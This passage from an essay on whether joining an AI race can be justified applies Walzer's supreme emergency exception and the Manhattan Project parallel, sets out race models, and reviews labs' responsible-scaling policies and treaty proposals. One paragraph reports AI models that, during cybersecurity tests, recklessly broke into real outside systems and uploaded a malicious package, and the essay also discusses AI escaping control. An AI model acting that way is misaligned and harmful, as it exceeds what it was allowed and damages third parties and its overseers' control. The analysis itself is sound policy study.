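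Racing also has a defense that the bombing lacked, because a racing state endangers civilians as a side effect, whereas the British aimed at them. Bellamy's ban covers only intentional attacks on civilians, and he allows leaders in an emergency to run greater risks with civilians' lives while attacking military targets. So even someone who rejects Walzer's exception could accept some racing. But Walzer himself says that not intending civilian deaths is too easy a standard. He thinks soldiers must accept more danger to themselves if that will spare civilians. By analogy, a racing state would have to accept a smaller lead in return for a safer system.

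Another difficulty is that both sides may claim the exception. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, by Jeremy Waldron, considers whether enemies could also use the idea. If a decisive advantage in AI would let a state dominate the world, the Chinese government has reason to fear an American advantage. Each state's preparations would then help convince the other that it faced a real emergency.

### The race against a German bomb

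The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the closest historical parallel to racing. German chemists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and a secret German programme began the following spring. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), all five major powers tried to build a bomb during the war. Many of the scientists who urged America to build one were refugees from Europe. Walzer thinks they faced a supreme emergency of their own, since a bomb in Hitler's hands could have decided the war.

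The fear that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, tells the story in an interview with Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe quickly calculated that such a reaction was incredibly unlikely, and more detailed work by Emil Konopinski persuaded him that it was impossible. According to Physics Today, the burning air would always lose energy through X-rays faster than the reaction produced it. The report that Häggström quotes, which calls for further research, dates from 1946, a year after the first test, so it does not show that anyone ignored such a warning beforehand.

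Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, remained worried for longer. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million, a figure quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. She also reported him saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and said there had never been any chance of igniting the air.

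If Buck was right, Compton capped the risk he would impose and would not have raised the cap even to prevent a Nazi victory. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the cap amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. The risk from the 10% project is more than 30,000 times as high. The first test also took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so whatever risk people believed they were taking by then, they were not taking it to escape the Nazis.

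### Rotblat leaves

In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat says he worked on the bomb to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

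Few others questioned whether to continue. Rotblat recalls that the most common reason for continuing was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. These were the scientists with a social conscience, and he thought most of the rest were content to let others decide how to use their work.

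In a later recollection that Underwood (2009) quotes in *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat says he realised the fear of a German bomb was groundless as soon as he reached Los Alamos in early 1944. He saw how enormous an effort the Americans needed, even with resources the war had hardly touched, and inferred that Germany could not be close. He still stayed for most of the year. Officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target by May 1943, but IEER's *Always the target* reports that the scientists did not know this. When Rotblat decided to leave, the authorities forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues, who might have found them persuasive.

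A justification based on rivalry depends on a particular danger, so it lapses when that danger ends, even if the work is almost finished. A new rival could justify continuing only if the danger from that rival were great enough on its own, so Groves could not simply substitute the Soviet Union for Germany in the argument.

The justification can also lapse while the rival is still dangerous. Nazi Germany was as evil in late 1942 as in 1940, but by then Britain had other ways to defeat it. Similarly, a state could lose its justification for racing if an enforceable agreement became available, even if its rival had not yet slowed down.

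American leaders said that dropping the atomic bomb on Hiroshima would prevent the huge loss of life that an invasion of Japan would bring. But much of the danger came from their insistence on unconditional surrender, and Walzer thinks they owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. Similarly, if a government insists on AI supremacy when parity would keep its citizens safe, some of the danger it cites comes from its own aim.

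Defenders of racing can reply that an AI race may never have a moment like Germany's surrender. A country that relaxed because its rival was behind might let the rival catch up, and copying is easier than inventing, as Soviet spies showed by stealing American and British atomic secrets. Walzer concedes something similar about nuclear deterrence when he says that supreme emergency has become a permanent condition. But he tolerates deterrence, uneasily, because a threat kills nobody as long as it works, whereas a new AI system might cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to use it. A permanent emergency would also mean that an exception meant for rare cases applies all the time, so a state would need regular, independent reviews of how close its rival is, which the scientists at Los Alamos did not have.

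### Aschenbrenner and American policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote him as saying that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is not yet out of the race, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". American officials have used similar language. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

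Aschenbrenner's claim, if true, would probably satisfy the condition that the danger be exceptional. Imminence is harder to show. The possibility that China will catch up is a danger, but it doesn't show that disaster is close. He could answer that waiting for imminence makes no sense with this technology, because once a rival has a decisive advantage it is too late to respond. This is a good argument for preparing early. A town that needs three years to raise its dam, and expects a flood in four, should start now. But while the flood is still distant, the town is justified only in raising the dam, not in drowning the farmer. Similarly, a government could fund safety research, protect its laboratories from spies and negotiate long before it was entitled to run a serious risk of extinction.

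The Action Plan's demand for victory is a weaker justification still, because a country can lose the race and remain free. Walzer writes that defeat in war can mean anything from a minor change of borders or the loss of face to the murder of millions, and only the worst of these defeats could amount to a supreme emergency. He also warns that leaders use words like "emergency" to prepare people for acts they would otherwise reject. OpenAI has argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would harm America's chances in the race against China, but a publisher may reasonably doubt that paying her for her books would lead to a defeat that severe.

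### Is domination as bad as extinction?

Even if a rival's victory would bring lasting tyranny, a government still has to compare that with the death of everyone. Walzer gives some support to those who think the two are comparable. He says a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be literally unbearable, and he ranks the survival and freedom of political communities among the highest values. AI could also make tyranny much harder to escape. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse to shoot, and a regime that replaced them with machines that reliably followed orders might last indefinitely.

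Still, Walzer doesn't find the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" believable, because he doubts that anyone really preferred a nuclear holocaust to the expansion of Soviet power. Most people who live under dictatorships want to go on living, and their children may one day be free. Someone may choose to die rather than submit, and others may admire her for it, but she can't make that choice for her neighbours. Billions of people already live under authoritarian governments, and they would gain much less from a gamble with their lives to preserve other people's freedom.

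The comparison also assumes that the racing state would use its victory well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that any group in control of AGI, including one within a democracy, could use it to dominate the world. Racing therefore averts only the harm that the rival would probably do beyond what one's own government would do, and that government might change at the next election.

These judgements greatly affect the result. In the earlier example, racing lowered the chance of domination by 20 points and raised the chance of extinction by 2. If the rival would dominate the whole world, the five-times rule would permit racing as long as domination were at least half as bad as death. If the rival would dominate only the alliance of one billion people, domination would have to be at least four times as bad as death.

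## Whether joining the race lowers the total risk

In the earlier example, the careful developer lowered the total risk from 20% to 17% by joining the race, but only because its system was 10% risky and its rival's 24%. If its own system had been 16% risky, joining would have left the total unchanged, and at 18% it would have raised it. Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims about numbers like these, and their truth depends on how developers react to one another and how much safer one of them really is than the rest.

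### What teams choose in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

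Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams with enmity *e* between them, and nobody knows how capable anyone is. If a team at safety level *s* cuts its precautions a little, it becomes slightly more likely to win. This gains it *s* × *e* / μ per unit of safety given up, where μ is how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, a loss of 1/*n* per unit. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or keep full safety if that figure is above 1. The danger therefore rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as capability matters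 more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
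| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows another team is close behind does the same. Adding a team usually increases the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is strong and has little reason to take risks.

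A developer that resembles the other teams will therefore usually raise the total risk by joining. A defender of racing will reply that the careful developer differs from the other teams, and the model does not allow for one team to care more about safety than the others do.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Each chooses a safety of one half, so the risk is 50%. A third team then joins and always takes every precaution. If the others ignored it, it would win about 4% of the time, which would lower the risk by about 1.9 points, to about 48%. But the others respond to the extra competition by cutting their own precautions, which adds back about 1.8 points and leaves the risk at 49.9%.

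A head start helps, but not by much. If it is worth half as much as dropping all precautions, the careful team wins 23% of the time. The other two teams then build systems with a 62% risk instead of 50%, and the total risk falls only to 47%. Joining the race therefore averts about 1.3 points of risk for each point it provokes, even though the careful team's own system is perfectly safe.

These figures assume the greatest enmity the model allows, and less hostile teams would take fewer risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study another option, in which developers promise to share very large profits.

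### When developers can respond to each other

Teams in this model choose only once, while real developers watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety.

The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leader stops at a certain distance ahead of safety and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A developer that wrongly believes its rival will never slow down could then help start an avoidable race.

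Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. A firm that can temporarily hide what it has built can gain a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. Ignorance helps in the older model because developers can't respond to each other. Real developers can, so the newer result is probably the better guide, and it favours companies telling each other what their unreleased systems can do.

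*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

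Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chooses the strength of competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The 75% therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast, and the comparisons are more useful. If every racing lab spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed amount, the risk would still be about 54%. A careful developer that promises more safety research but still races at full speed is therefore leaving out the change that would help more, which is slowing down.

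Gan also gives defenders of racing some support. When one lab alone slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Each lab bears only a share of the danger it adds, so it still gains from hurrying. In an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that hurts only themselves, so even a selfish developer has some reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker when a disaster would hurt everyone.

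### Does racing make rivals race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor is racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to speed up its own work and reach AGI before others. A company could therefore build frontier AI without racing if it would readily give up speed for safety.

They think advocates of racing treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, and they assign each outcome a value for one side. They then revise the values three times:

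| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Advocates of racing think it is the better choice whatever the other side does. The first revision reflects dangers that remain even if engineers learn to make AI do what they intend, such as preventive war, or AI that locates nuclear submarines and tempts one side to strike first. The second reflects doubts about whether a small lead would let anyone dominate the world, since rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centres that run it. The third adds the benefits of joint safety research and of limits that each side can verify.

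The argument depends mostly on the last revision, which is also the most optimistic. On the values in the third row, holding back is never better than racing, and it is worse if there is any chance that the other side will race. The fourth row is the only one in which each side does best by holding back when the other does. On those values, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than one-third likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the values matters, so the one-third figure is just an illustration.

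In every row, racing is better than holding back if the opponent is certain to race. They decline to endorse racing even in that case, partly because extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. But their main objection is that no opponent is certain to race, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to do so, because it gives the other side a reason to fear domination and may persuade it that a mutual halt is hopeless.

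How strong this effect must be to justify holding back depends on which values are used. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of holding back if one races. Holding back is then better only if it raises that chance above 80% on the advocates' values, or above 28% on the final values. So someone who expects little from cooperation can accept that racing provokes rivals and still reasonably race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little, researchers moved freely between leading labs, and developers made many frontier models public. Political language has since become more competitive, at least on the American side. By September 2026, President Trump had said that the main thing in the AI race was beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

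Some rivals may still race whatever anyone else does, as Carlsmith believes. If so, a developer that joins doesn't cause them to race, though it may make them hurry more. It can also help them unintentionally, because competitors can train their own systems on a leading model's answers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies can currently keep a well-resourced state from stealing their models. A careful developer that advances the frontier may therefore also advance a reckless rival's capabilities, and premise 4 has to count that as part of the risk the developer imposes.

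### Does safety research need the frontier?

A second good reply from defenders of racing is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, because results from weak systems may not hold for stronger ones. Advanced models may also do much of the research themselves. If safety knowledge comes mainly from progress at the frontier, slowing that progress delays the knowledge as well as the danger.

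Gan's figures are vulnerable to this argument. In Gan's model, delay helps because researchers keep learning in the meantime, at a rate that doesn't depend on how capable AI is. If they learned nothing until the next AI system arrived, going slower would only prolong the exposure to existing systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even if researchers need each new generation of models, they also need time to study it. If racing doubles the pace, they have half as long before the next generation replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, and finding that it is dangerous is of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. Other problems, such as reaching an agreement between the United States and China, depend on laws and negotiations that better models can hardly speed up.

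Researchers do need frontier models, but this justifies less than defenders of joining the race claim, because researchers can study an advanced model without having built it first. A careful developer could match its rivals' systems without exceeding them, or seek access to those systems for outside researchers. Its discoveries would sometimes come too late for a rival's newest release, which is a real drawback, but a developer that deliberately stayed just behind the leader would put much less pressure on everyone else.

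### Who counts as careful?

The racing argument also needs the careful developer to be much safer than its rival. Suppose each is equally likely to finish first. The ratio of risk averted to risk imposed is then the risk the rival's system would pose without a race, divided by the sum of the risk from the developer's own system and the extra risk from making the rival hurry. If the two systems would be equally dangerous without that hurry, the ratio can't be above 1.

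Events in 2026 made it harder to tell which developers are careful. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic (2026) explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal anything. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

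One can't rank the companies by counting their incidents, because a company that investigates its tests thoroughly will find more problems than one that doesn't look. Anthropic also deserves credit for choosing to publish. But these were failures of containment and of the models' judgement, which a careful developer is supposed to be especially good at preventing. Similar incidents at three leading companies suggest that the gap between the best company and the others may be smaller than premise 4 requires.

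People inside the industry have expressed similar doubts. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. If he is right, the careful developer may be the safest of several companies that are all moving too fast.

Developers also disagree about who the reckless rival is. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would happen without him anyway. Some of his competitors would presumably name him among the people they are racing to forestall. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even people who try to act responsibly are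 likely to disagree about what is safe.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Disagreement is especially dangerous when anyone can act alone, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each honestly estimates whether it would do good. It happens if even one of them thinks it would. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic person, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

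Suppose that building a certain system would raise the total risk, but each developer has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly concluding that it would lower it. With one developer, the chance that somebody builds it is 20%. With five it is 67%, and with ten it is 89%, even though each developer is as careful as before. If the five agreed to go ahead only when most of them judged that it would lower the risk, the chance would fall to about 6%.

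Real developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so their errors are not independent. This weakens the curse, but it also makes a majority vote less reliable, because the developers may all be wrong together.

A defender of racing can also appeal to the curse. If cautious developers drop out, those who remain will tend to be the ones who most underestimate the danger, which is what premise 3 says. But a developer can't tell from its own confidence whether it is one of the cautious developers or one of those who underestimate the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" in which players' different beliefs about safety create a "saviour premium". A developer that sincerely thinks only it can be trusted has a strong reason to hurry, and so does a rival that thinks the same about itself.

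The money at stake can bias a developer's judgement towards building, even when everyone involved is honest. A manager choosing between one more safety study and a product launch can always find a good reason to launch. It is therefore sensible to give weight to the judgement of well-informed people who disagree, particularly those who would gain nothing from the project.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise. This is a reason not to let a developer be the only judge of whether its own participation makes the world safer, though one case doesn't show that every developer's estimates are biased.

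### A treaty, sabotage or a pause

Even if joining the race would lower the total risk, it isn't necessary when a less harmful option would lower the risk as much. The most ambitious alternative is the international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

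The agreement would limit the number of calculations used to train a new AI model. Training that uses more than 10²⁴ would be illegal, and training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could go on using existing AI. Since better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power, the agreement would also restrict some research.

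Inspectors could check compliance because training frontier models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that this would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not exist. They also admit that it would give up benefits from AI, end the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It gets harder with time, as chips spread and researchers learn to do more with fewer of them.

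Their estimates of what smaller steps would achieve support the case for racing. If America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. But the leader could also use a six-month lead to work on safety without falling behind, which makes it harder to excuse rushing a release by a few weeks.

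A developer may say that it can race and campaign for a treaty at the same time. Whether joining the race then lowers the total risk depends on how it affects the treaty's chances. Suppose a treaty would remove the danger entirely and has a 30% chance of success. In the example where joining lowers the risk from 20% to 17%, the overall risk is then 14% if the developer stays out and about 12% if it joins. But if joining reduced the treaty's chance of success to below about 18%, it would raise the overall risk. If the developer's evidence and influence made a treaty more likely, joining would lower the overall risk further.

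Deterrence is another alternative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first covertly, then with cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Such threats might delay superintelligence, but they wouldn't stop researchers from finding ways to train powerful AI with less equipment. If companies learned to block sabotage, only bombing would be left, and a state might bomb by mistake or start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or racing makes nuclear escalation more likely. A state that relied on deterrence would also endanger people who had not agreed to it, so it would need its own lesser-evil justification.

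### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slowing the frontier so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

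This weakens premise 3 where the feared rival is another American company. If the heads of four leading companies all want to slow down together, none can easily describe the others as determined to race whatever happens. Their statements are weak evidence of what they will do, though, and the companies' next joint commitment was much more modest. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

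Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Audits might reduce the danger by improving precautions, but each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

The American and Chinese governments have also begun to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two results as the White House. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

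Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained how this would work.

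None of these reported agreements limits the training of more powerful systems or provides for inspections. A channel for incidents could stop an accident from turning into a war, and human control of weapons matters for its own sake, but companies in both countries are still free to build the next model as quickly as before. A defender of racing can fairly say that no treaty is available yet, but that is a better excuse for a company than for the two governments that could negotiate one.

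## Company safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Without a treaty, AI companies have had to decide for themselves how far a competitor's carelessness excuses their own. Some have included their answer in their published safety policies, and Anthropic's answer has become more permissive since 2023.

### An exception for emergencies

In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with Holden Karnofsky on the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Scaling means training ever larger and more capable models. A company with such a policy names in advance the abilities it would consider too dangerous without particular safeguards, and promises not to scale further until it has those safeguards. METR saw that if only cautious companies made such promises, they would slow down while incautious ones carried on as fast as they could, and the world might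 end up less safe.

It therefore suggested an escape clause. A developer might continue scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried every other way of preventing this, including campaigning intensively for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for everyone, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

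The duty to exhaust other options is a strict version of the necessity condition. But METR wrote only that developers might continue "in some scenarios", and it did not require that continuing reduce the total risk. Even if a rival is reckless, a second developer may do nothing to reduce the danger.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closer to requiring this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how the wording changed. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless the actor was stopped, and AI would help with the defence. This is much like Walzer's supreme emergency, with the useful added condition that the exceptional measure has to work.

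The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The reason given, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". Anthropic would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

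Anthropic would have been helping to avert a catastrophe under the 2023 wording, but under the 2024 wording it only had to avoid adding much to one. Glover's weapons scientist had the same excuse, that he added little to the harm. The excuse may be true, but a developer that averts nothing cannot justify the danger it adds as the lesser evil. It can at most argue that the danger is small enough for ordinary benefits to justify, as they justify the risk of a drive in the country.

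### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

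Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI allows itself to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It attaches four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
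4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI must wait until the rival has acted, which is a real restriction because much of the racing argument depends on forecasts of what a rival will do. OpenAI's safeguards must also be more protective than the rival's, so two companies can't use the clause against each other. But OpenAI does not have to try persuading the other company or its government first. The clause also allows the overall risk to rise, as long as the increase isn't "meaningful", whereas premise 4 requires the risk to fall. OpenAI has a lot of room to decide what counts as meaningful.

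The reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival's chatbot will already explain how to make a nerve agent, a would-be poisoner gains little if OpenAI's chatbot explains it too. The reasoning is weaker when the danger is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's system safer. If the rival's system has a 5% chance of escaping and OpenAI's has an independent 5% chance, OpenAI's system raises the chance that at least one escapes from 5% to nearly 10%.

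Competitors also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. An internal group of OpenAI leaders considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore change a decision without OpenAI formally lowering its standard, which the clause would require it to announce. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, which could reveal this influence.

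Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework's date. But OpenAI kept the framework, and in May 2026 it still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that commitment.

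Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, explains why the company changed its old policy, which limited the absolute risk from its own models whatever other developers did. Anthropic now holds that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

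Premises 3 and 4 of the racing argument have thus become company policy. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports, but it does not guarantee that these will meet the standard it recommends.

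Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons when it announced the change: governments had moved slowly, the policy climate had come to favour competitiveness, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. A report by the research organisation RAND had found that the highest standard of protection against theft by states was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, gives most weight to what he calls the grey zone, a possibly long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet convince others that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons. Nine months later, despite much research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.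 Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money.

He also thinks the old promise distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work, so they were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not believe they made unreasonable decisions.

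The second argument is better. A company that suffers badly whenever it finds a danger will tend to find fewer dangers. The grey zone explains why a pause might fail to move governments, but it doesn't show that continuing is permissible. A driver whose brakes pass one test and fail another can't prove that they are dangerous, yet pedestrians would still want him to leave the car at home. Karnofsky could reply that somebody with worse brakes will drive instead. He may be right, but showing this requires evidence about the other driver, which the first driver's doubts about his own brakes don't provide.

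Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause by Anthropic could be right in some future circumstances, and not only because of its consequences. He also would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, which is another form of the necessity condition. But he opposes promising a pause in advance, because he doubts that anyone can write down the circumstances that would justify one.

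### When rivals are close and careless

An appendix to version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
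| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

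Mowshowitz points out that the appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic faces a strong competitor with worse safety measures and has no significant lead over it. The racing argument is about this case, and Anthropic makes no specific promise to delay in it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and it had clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

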